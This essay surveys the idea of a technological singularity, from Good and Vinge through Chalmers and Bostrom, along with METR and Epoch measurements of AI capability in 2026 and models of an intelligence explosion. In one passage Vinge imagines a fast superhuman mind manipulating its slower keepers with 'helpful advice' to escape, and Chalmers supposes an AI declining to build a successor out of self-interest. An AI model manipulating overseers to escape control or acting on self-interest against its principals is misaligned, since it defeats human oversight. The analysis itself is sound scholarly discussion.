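# The Singularity as an Encounter with Superintelligent Minds: Building Them, Becoming Them, or Hearing from Them

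## What would it mean to meet a superintelligent mind, and why is that called the Singularity?

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothetical point in history at which minds greater than human ones begin to drive events, so that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Such a mind is usually called a superintelligence, meaning one that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all cognitive domains. Writers have proposed three ways people might encounter one. Engineers might build it as a machine. People might turn themselves into it by biological or technical means, called intelligence amplification. Or astronomers might detect one that arose elsewhere, through SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

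The idea of the Singularity developed around superintelligent machines and enhanced people. Aliens came into it late and fit the term less well.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. For example, 1/x has no value at zero and grows without limit near it. The standard example in physics is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives an infinite density and so no usable prediction. When the word was later applied to history, it took on both the idea of runaway growth and the idea that prediction fails, and different authors have emphasised one or the other.

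The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word "singularity" to technology, though we know this only through his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958 Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Superhuman minds, which that remark did not mention, entered the discussion in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones in an "intelligence explosion".

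Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, joined the two ideas. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the term's present use to a 1983 opinion article by Vinge, and its wider circulation to a paper Vinge gave ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reasoned from the evolutionary past. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, in which every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations at far higher speeds would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

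Vinge called this a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought writers of "hard" science fiction, his own field, had already begun to feel it. These writers try to work out concretely what technology may do, and they had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations ran into something unknowable much sooner, "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge differed from von Neumann, whom he read as still thinking of normal progress. He thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

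The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*, and shifted its meaning again, towards smooth exponential trends in technology. By then it had several meanings. Chalmers cites a taxonomy by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, that separates an "accelerating change" school around Kurzweil, an "event horizon" school around Vinge and an "intelligence explosion" school around Good. Yudkowsky objected that these do not form a single thesis. Kurzweil extends today's trend lines past the arrival of superhuman minds, and if that is legitimate, then Vinge is wrong that we cannot predict what happens after they arrive.

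Chalmers himself sorts the uses by strength. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-quickening technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he takes to be the core one, it is Good's intelligence explosion, in which more intelligent machines design machines more intelligent still. The very strict sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity, and a short sum shows how they could. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are machines running on the newest hardware. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that six months, and

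2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

Infinitely many generations fit into four years. If each is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence also passes every finite level by the end of the fourth year. Chalmers grants that this is physically impossible, since finite energy alone would prevent it. But he argues that the physical limits may lie far above the human level, so the name "singularity" is "not altogether inappropriate" for a process that stops short of infinity.

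The differences matter for reading the news. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", adding that it belonged to one exponential curve with no single tipping point, which is close to the loose sense. The claim that minds greater than human ones are already directing events is separate and much stronger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity only "in the foothills". Vinge's sense is the useful one for comparing machines, enhanced people and aliens, because it depends on what kind of mind is driving events and leaves open where that mind came from. Chalmers's core sense would rule out aliens, because a message from another star is not a machine designing its successor.

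### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

All of this presupposes some notion of intelligence, and AI researchers have generally used a behavioural one. In the first of his Reith Lectures, quoted by McCarty (2021) in *tracking an unattributed quotation*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. This definition does not require consciousness. Chalmers also measures intelligence wholly by behaviour for the purposes of his argument because, he reasons, systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life.

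Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do, but definitions vary. The University of Notre Dame's philosophy teaching notes, *Will computers ever become more*, require a system to do all or almost all of the things an ordinary adult can do. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a definition of human-level machine intelligence that requires only the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A system that did most jobs competently but could not bring up a child would meet Bostrom's definition but not Notre Dame's. A forecast of AGI therefore means little unless readers know which definition it uses.

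Chalmers distinguishes two levels above human intelligence. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) instead classifies superintelligence by the way in which a mind is better than a human one. *Superintelligence 5*, an instalment of an online reading guide to the book, summarises this classification.

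A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. At a millionfold speed-up, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. Bostrom considered large speed-ups like this plausible for machines because electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more of them or better organisation. It is strongest on tasks that can be split into parts. It helps less with looking up a fact on the internet, the reading guide's example, because ten ordinary people searching side by side find the fact only a little sooner than one would, while one person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner.

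Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture. Such a mind could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it need not be faster at the ones they can. Its advantage over humans would resemble the advantage humans have over other animals, or that most people have over someone who lacks a common cognitive faculty. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so all three could eventually do the same tasks.

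Vinge had drawn part of this distinction twenty years earlier. He used "weak superhumanity" to mean a human-equivalent mind running at a very high clock speed, and he thought even that could be dangerous. He argued that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could surely, over some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Strong superhumanity involves more than speed. Vinge asked whether living a thousand years as a dog at very high speed would add up to any human insight, and plainly thought it would not. He complained that most speculation rests on the weak model, and believed the best guesses about a world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong one.

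Chalmers and Bostrom disagree about whether speed alone can make a mind superintelligent. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed with no other relevant change is no increase in intelligence, which would disqualify Bostrom's first form of superintelligence. This keeps the philosophical argument tidy, but it would be little help to anyone who had to compete with a mind that does a year's thinking in a few minutes, and the practical literature mostly sides with Bostrom.

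### Where the three routes come from

Vinge listed four means by which science might bring about the Singularity:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

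Humans bring about every item on the list. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which the first three largely depend on, and the variety of means made him more confident. He grouped networks and interfaces under intelligence amplification, which he thought was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He wrote in 1993 that the internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

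Bostrom's book has a similar list of paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour), biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Emulation is the main addition. The two authors weigh the human paths differently. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom presents human enhancement as an indirect path to machine superintelligence, because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science and machines would overtake them sooner. He thought this might still be worthwhile if more competent people then oversaw the change.

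Whether the human routes produce greater-than-human intelligence depends on the baseline. Chalmers uses current human standards, so a person with a brain implant who outthinks everyone alive can count as greater than human, as Vinge's list requires. Without a fixed baseline, one could say that this person is still human, so nothing has exceeded human intelligence.

Aliens appear on neither list, but writers who think of the event as an encounter added them. The best known is Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist who heads the Galileo Project, a search for objects near Earth that extraterrestrial civilisations may have made. In The Debrief's *Will ET or AI Represent Our First Encounter with Superhuman Intelligence*, Loeb asks whether people will first recognise superhuman intelligence in aliens or in AI, and says the prospects are good that it will happen "either way, in the coming decade". The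 index of his writings, *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb*, dates the essay to 25 May 2024, so the decade ends in 2034. He repeated the thought in another essay two weeks later. Science Times' *Harvard Professor Says We Might Encounter Superhuman Intelligence on Earth* (2024) reports it as a forecast that superhuman intelligence may confront humanity within ten years, from both artificial and extraterrestrial sources.

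The forecast is weaker than it sounds. Either AI or aliens could fulfill it, so it predicts nothing definite about aliens. Loeb doesn't estimate how likely his own search is to succeed. For AI, he gives a rough argument based on size. He expects a language model with more connections than a human brain has synapses to be as unpredictable and fascinating as a human mind, but this doesn't show that it would be superhuman. In a later interview, which IBTimes UK's *Are Aliens Even Real* describes, he spoke of the coming decades and made the great change conditional on someone finding evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence.

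Air & Space Magazine's *Reaching the Singularity May be Humanity’s Greatest and Last Accomplishment* gives a reason to connect the Singularity with SETI: if other civilisations resemble ours but are older, they may already have been through a singularity, and a successful search might find what came out of it.

### What an encounter requires

People can meet a superintelligent mind only if it exists, they can observe it, and they recognise it as superintelligent. The routes differ in which of these conditions are hard to satisfy.

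Superintelligent machines and enhanced people will exist only if somebody makes them, whereas alien minds either exist already or don't, so the work is in looking for them. Even nearby objects could escape notice. In The Debrief's *Will Contact With Non-Human Intelligence Involve Aliens or AI*, Loeb writes that the largest telescopes cannot pick up sunlight reflected from a metre-sized probe unless it comes within a distance comparable to the Earth's diameter. From the impact rate of meteors that he takes to be interstellar, he estimates that millions of metre-scale objects from outside the solar system are within the Earth's orbit at any given time. Almost all would be rocks, but some might be dead equipment. A piece of alien space trash would be evidence that a mind once existed, but finding it would not be an encounter with that mind. Even for a working probe, Loeb calls it "the critical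 unknown" whether its intelligence exceeds ours.

A detection might also fall short of the Singularity in Vinge's sense. A faint signal from a distant star could prove that greater minds exist and still leave humans in charge of events on Earth. Alien minds could drive those events only if they came here, or if people understood and used what they sent.

A superintelligent mind could be hard to recognize on every route. Vinge expected the decisive step in AI to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and imagined them protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic". Loeb expects human pride to delay recognition, because people tend to play down the unfamiliar and may keep doing so after a superhuman intelligence is in front of them. According to Science Times, his lunch companion Nicolas Berggruen suggested that extraterrestrial superintelligence probably surrounds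 us unnoticed. No evidence could count against that suggestion as it stands, which is a reason to give it little weight. In the same report, Loeb said that the human brain may be unable to understand an alien superintelligence, and that people might need an artificial one to do it for them. If so, it would matter whether people built an artificial superintelligence before they encountered an alien one.

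Ordinary tests are of limited help in measuring a superintelligent mind, because a perfect score cannot show how far the subject's ability exceeds the test. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get the maximum score on any written intelligence test then in existence. A lesser mind can often check results, however. A weak chess player can tell that he has lost, and someone who could never have found a proof may be able to follow it.

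### Whether "smarter than human" means anything

Loeb notes that AI systems may make trivial mistakes on some tasks while showing superhuman intelligence on others. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had already treated such unevenness as a reason to give up the word "superhuman". *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) argued that intelligence is a complex of many types of cognition and has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Zoologists have no measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can, but it has other abilities that are much weaker than ours.

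Kelly sees artificial minds as more of the same. Calculators and search engines surpassed humans long ago in arithmetic and recall, but nobody calls them superhuman because people still do many other things better. He accepts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions, but denies that any one entity will do everything better. Engineers always face trade-offs, he argues, and a general-purpose device performs worse than specialised ones. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat humans at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He prefers to call the coming minds "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above it.

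Kelly is right that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, but two minds can sometimes be compared without one. If one mind does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it comes out ahead however one weights the tasks. Stuart Russell makes this reply in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), arguing that a machine could exceed humans in all the relevant dimensions and would then be smarter even by Kelly's strict standard. Kelly argues from trade-offs that this will not happen, and he might turn out to be right about the engineering.

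Russell's second reply does not depend on it. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, and the phrase "smarter than a chimpanzee" has no meaning. Russell writes that this is "cold comfort" to chimpanzees and other species that survive only because humans allow it. Chimpanzees' better short-term memory did not protect them. Superiority across a wide enough range of tasks determines who depends on whom, and definitions like Bostrom's, which includes the words "virtually all", already allow for occasional exceptions.

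Chalmers shows that we can drop the notion of intelligence and instead compare systems on particular capacities, such as programming ability, and ask which other capacities rise with them. He treats this as an open question for each capacity, but finds it easier to believe that the ability to do science would rise than that the capacity for happiness would.

So the objection does not rule out superintelligence, but it counts against the idea of a single threshold. A mind may pass the human level in mathematics years before it does in running a business, and two careful observers could date the encounter differently because they care about different tasks. The objection also makes the alien case harder to judge. People can choose tasks for a machine and look at the results, but they could not test the senders of a radio signal this way. The signal would show that its senders could build a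 transmitter, which humans can also do, and people would have to guess at their other abilities unless the message revealed more.

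## How close are today's AI systems to general intelligence?

Researchers can try to measure how far today's AI systems are from general intelligence by setting them tasks and marking the results. A score alone is hard to interpret, though. A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent on an exam has improved, but the score does not show how much harder the remaining questions are or whether they resemble any work people do. To address this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many exams into a single scale.

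### Ability in human hours

METR's measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

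p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task, while h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

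The horizon measures task difficulty, though many people mistake it for the time an AI can work alone. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Even at the 50% horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

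The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the update's headline findings that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

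The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. By March 2026 the older set of tasks had become too easy for the best models, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The curve fitting can also lower a model's estimate when its results improve. When METR (2026) counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, which had actually failed a few of them, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those few failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

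The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so "about a week" is a rough figure.

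A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

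### A week of whose work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people whose times set the human baseline had no prior context, much like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the codebase's maintainers, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio carries over, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider roughly two to eight hours.

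Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks the problem is much worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. By Faisal's account, the real-world horizon at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolations were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. Because Naam compared company data with estimates derived from benchmark scores, these ratios don't directly measure error in METR's measurements. If the companies count the time an experienced employee would need, the difference in speed between insiders and newcomers could also account for a factor of 5 or more. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite.

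Today's systems also fall short on tasks that require judgment. In METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations for its researchers to use. Staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few such tasks to fit a trend. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

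### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale, even when their abilities differ too much for any single test to compare them. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks and fits a curve to each, linking a model's index value to its expected score on that benchmark. Models will soon max out a benchmark with a steep curve, while one with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range. The index has no natural unit, and no value on it corresponds to human level.

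Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154. Claude Fable 5 later took the lead with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. It noted that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed the index about twice as fast as before, according to a METR assessment that Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and AI's own work on AI research probably accounts for most of that speed-up.

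Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch also tested six leading models on real tasks from its own office work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index. Epoch is a research group, and its standard may well be higher than a typical worker could meet. But the result shows that a model can set a record on an index built from benchmarks and still fail at work the benchmarks leave out.

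### Exam questions and open problems

AI systems have improved quickly on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it. On a revised version, GPT-5.5 later scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

By late 2026, AI had settled several famous open problems in mathematics, which, unlike exam questions, have no answer key. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture that summer, 87 years after it was posed in algebraic geometry. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, proving that the equations mathematicians use to study fluid motion are "fatally flawed", as Scientific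 American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* puts it. It was only the second of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described an attempt by an unreleased version of Claude, which failed but improved a longstanding bound on a related problem. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated proofs, including one of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis that human experts have since worked through, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao called the proof the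 biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he and Claude had found. He had released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to TechSpot, two organisations that maintain the checking software and its library confirmed the proof within a day.

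Alpöge contributed considerably to the Riemann proof. According to his own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows what a mathematician can do with an AI, and the Navier-Stokes result is the better example of what AI systems can do with less help.

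### Where AI systems fall short

Vision is one weak point. Researchers often build benchmarks from questions that models have already got wrong, and Kwa and colleagues warned that this biases the comparison with humans, because researchers don't also seek out questions that people get wrong and models get right. But the weakness in vision appears even without such selection. *HumanSightBench* (2026) established that its 2,876 visual questions were easy for people independently of how models performed, and the models still had consistent weaknesses. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from pictures, the most common error was misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the image, ahead of faulty reasoning.

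Models can also be inconsistent. On about a third of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on some tries and failed on others. METR also notes that language models occasionally fail even tasks that should be very easy.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even after the researchers allowed for task length. But the models were improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

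### General, or superhuman in places?

Systems that surpass experts in some fields but fail at easy tasks seem not yet to be general. Inconsistency and weak judgment are better evidence of this than errors with pictures, because they affect nearly every job. A blind mathematician has general intelligence, and one could regard a model's poor sight as a similar handicap. If a job has 20 easy steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right only about 54% of the time. A good worker notices and repairs slips, and Kwa and colleagues found that newer models had become much better at this, but that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback, where slips are most likely to go unnoticed.

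However, the tasks that AI systems fail at keep changing. During 2026, Anthropic's models went from below 10% to 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so an argument that AI falls short of general intelligence may soon be outdated if it relies on one particular task. This progress is a reason to expect the gap to narrow, but it does not show that the gap has closed, because generality depends on how many kinds of task AI systems still fail at, and real office work is still among them.

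On the rival view, superhuman ability can arrive field by field, so the first encounter with superintelligence has already partly begun. Kevin Kelly's example of the calculator is an obvious objection, since it beats people at arithmetic and nobody calls it superhuman. But a calculator follows a procedure that a person has already worked out, while the AI models that prove open problems in 2026 have to find one themselves. These models also write software.

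The Riemann proof has some of the strangeness that Vinge expected. Software has confirmed that it is correct, but people cannot yet read it. Alpöge tried a version that the AI had written in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it "slop". The AI may just have explained the proof badly. The experts who unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof could follow it, and Alpöge plans to write his own simpler version of the Riemann proof.

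Mathematicians have arguably begun to deal with an intelligence that exceeds theirs in parts of their subject. This is not the Singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires greater minds to drive events. In this work, people still chose the problems, paid for the computing and decided what to publish.

Much of the disagreement comes down to definitions, as the same evidence gives different verdicts:

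| Standard | Evidence that bears on it | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than experts in at least one demanding field | Open problems in mathematics | Met |
| Nearly all the cognitive work humans can do (AGI) | Week-long software tasks, but weak judgment and failure at Epoch's office work | Not met |
| Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human (Bostrom) | The same; most jobs also involve dealing with people, which METR's tasks leave out | Not met |
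| All or almost all that an ordinary adult can do (Notre Dame) | Errors in vision, inconsistency, weak judgment | Not met |
| Far beyond the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains (superintelligence) | Any of the failures above | Not met |

Years could separate the first row from the others. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, though it found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined. If a field's time horizon is a thousandth of software's and grows at the same rate, it needs ten doublings to reach software's current level. That would take three years at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, and nearly six years at the older pace of one every seven months.

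## Would a human-level machine lead to superintelligence, and how fast?

A machine that could do nearly all human cognitive work could also do AI research. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one, starts from this premise. Good called the first machine able to begin the series "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument leaves open how long each step would take and whether the steps would get smaller.

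### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers splits Good's reasoning into three premises. The equivalence premise is that within centuries there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades. The amplification premise is that this AI will lead to AI far more intelligent than any human, again within decades.

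Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow on purpose. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is trivially true.

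Chalmers has two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Opponents can reply that the brain depends on nonphysical processes that no machine reproduces, or that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

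The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't produce more intelligent children by getting better at it. A more faithful simulation of a brain is likewise no more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning is different, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and their developers have repeatedly improved them in these ways. The premise would still fail if human intelligence were at or near a limit, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached one. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are further evidence against a limit at the human level, at least in mathematics.

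The amplification premise is the least secure. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers could then build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, 49 such generations are enough to reach it.

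But returns may diminish. Suppose a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain then levels off at about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he expects returns to hold up. He points out that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But this is one hand-picked case, and it doesn't show whether the next equal gain in talent would achieve as much.

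The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that roughly match people's intuitive judgments of intelligence.

Even if improving some ability does lead to further improvement, that ability may be narrow. Machines might become ever better at programming without getting much better at science or at dealing with people, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Defeaters could also prevent an explosion. Energy or money might run out, people might decide against building such machines, or an advanced AI might conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thought the most likely reason an explosion would not happen was a lack of will or active prevention. When he discussed a government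 ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such machines first.

Chalmers notes that a system below human level could start the process leading to superintelligence if it were able to improve itself or design better systems. Evidence from today's AI models is therefore relevant, although none of them yet qualifies as AGI.

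### A model of the feedback loop

Some economic models compress many years of AI progress into months once AI does the research, as METR (2025) noted, while other researchers doubt that the effect would be so dramatic. Much of this disagreement concerns the exponents in one equation, which comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, meaning how much a given set of chips can do with it. L is research effort, and the constant θ sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, a research staff of constant size takes longer to double A each time, so a company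 has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips do more of it, and L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is larger than β, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many fit into a finite time T/(1 − 2^(β−λ)), where T is the time the first one takes.

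With a first doubling of six months, three values of λ − β give very different results:

| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 7 years | No finite time |

The sign of λ − β determines whether the curve ever reaches infinity, but it matters less over the first thousandfold increase. That increase takes 3.7 years if each doubling is slightly shorter than the last, and 7 years if each is slightly longer. Halving the length of the first doubling would halve both times. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the ratio of λ to β for several kinds of software, including chess engines and computer vision, and got values both above and below 1, where λ − β changes sign.

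No real quantity can follow the curve to infinity. In the fastest case, ten doublings take 19.8 months, and all the others would have to fit into the following three weeks. Experiments take time to run, and chips use energy. A program also needs some minimum number of operations to do a given task, so any chip has a best possible program. As software approaches that limit, improvements become harder to find, β becomes larger than λ, and the doublings lengthen again. Growth would eventually level off, though this could still happen far above the human level, as Chalmers expects. We can't tell from the equation, because a thousandfold gain in A means only that the same work needs a thousandth of the computing. We would also need to know how much more intelligent a machine could become by using the computing it saves.

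### When experiments need chips

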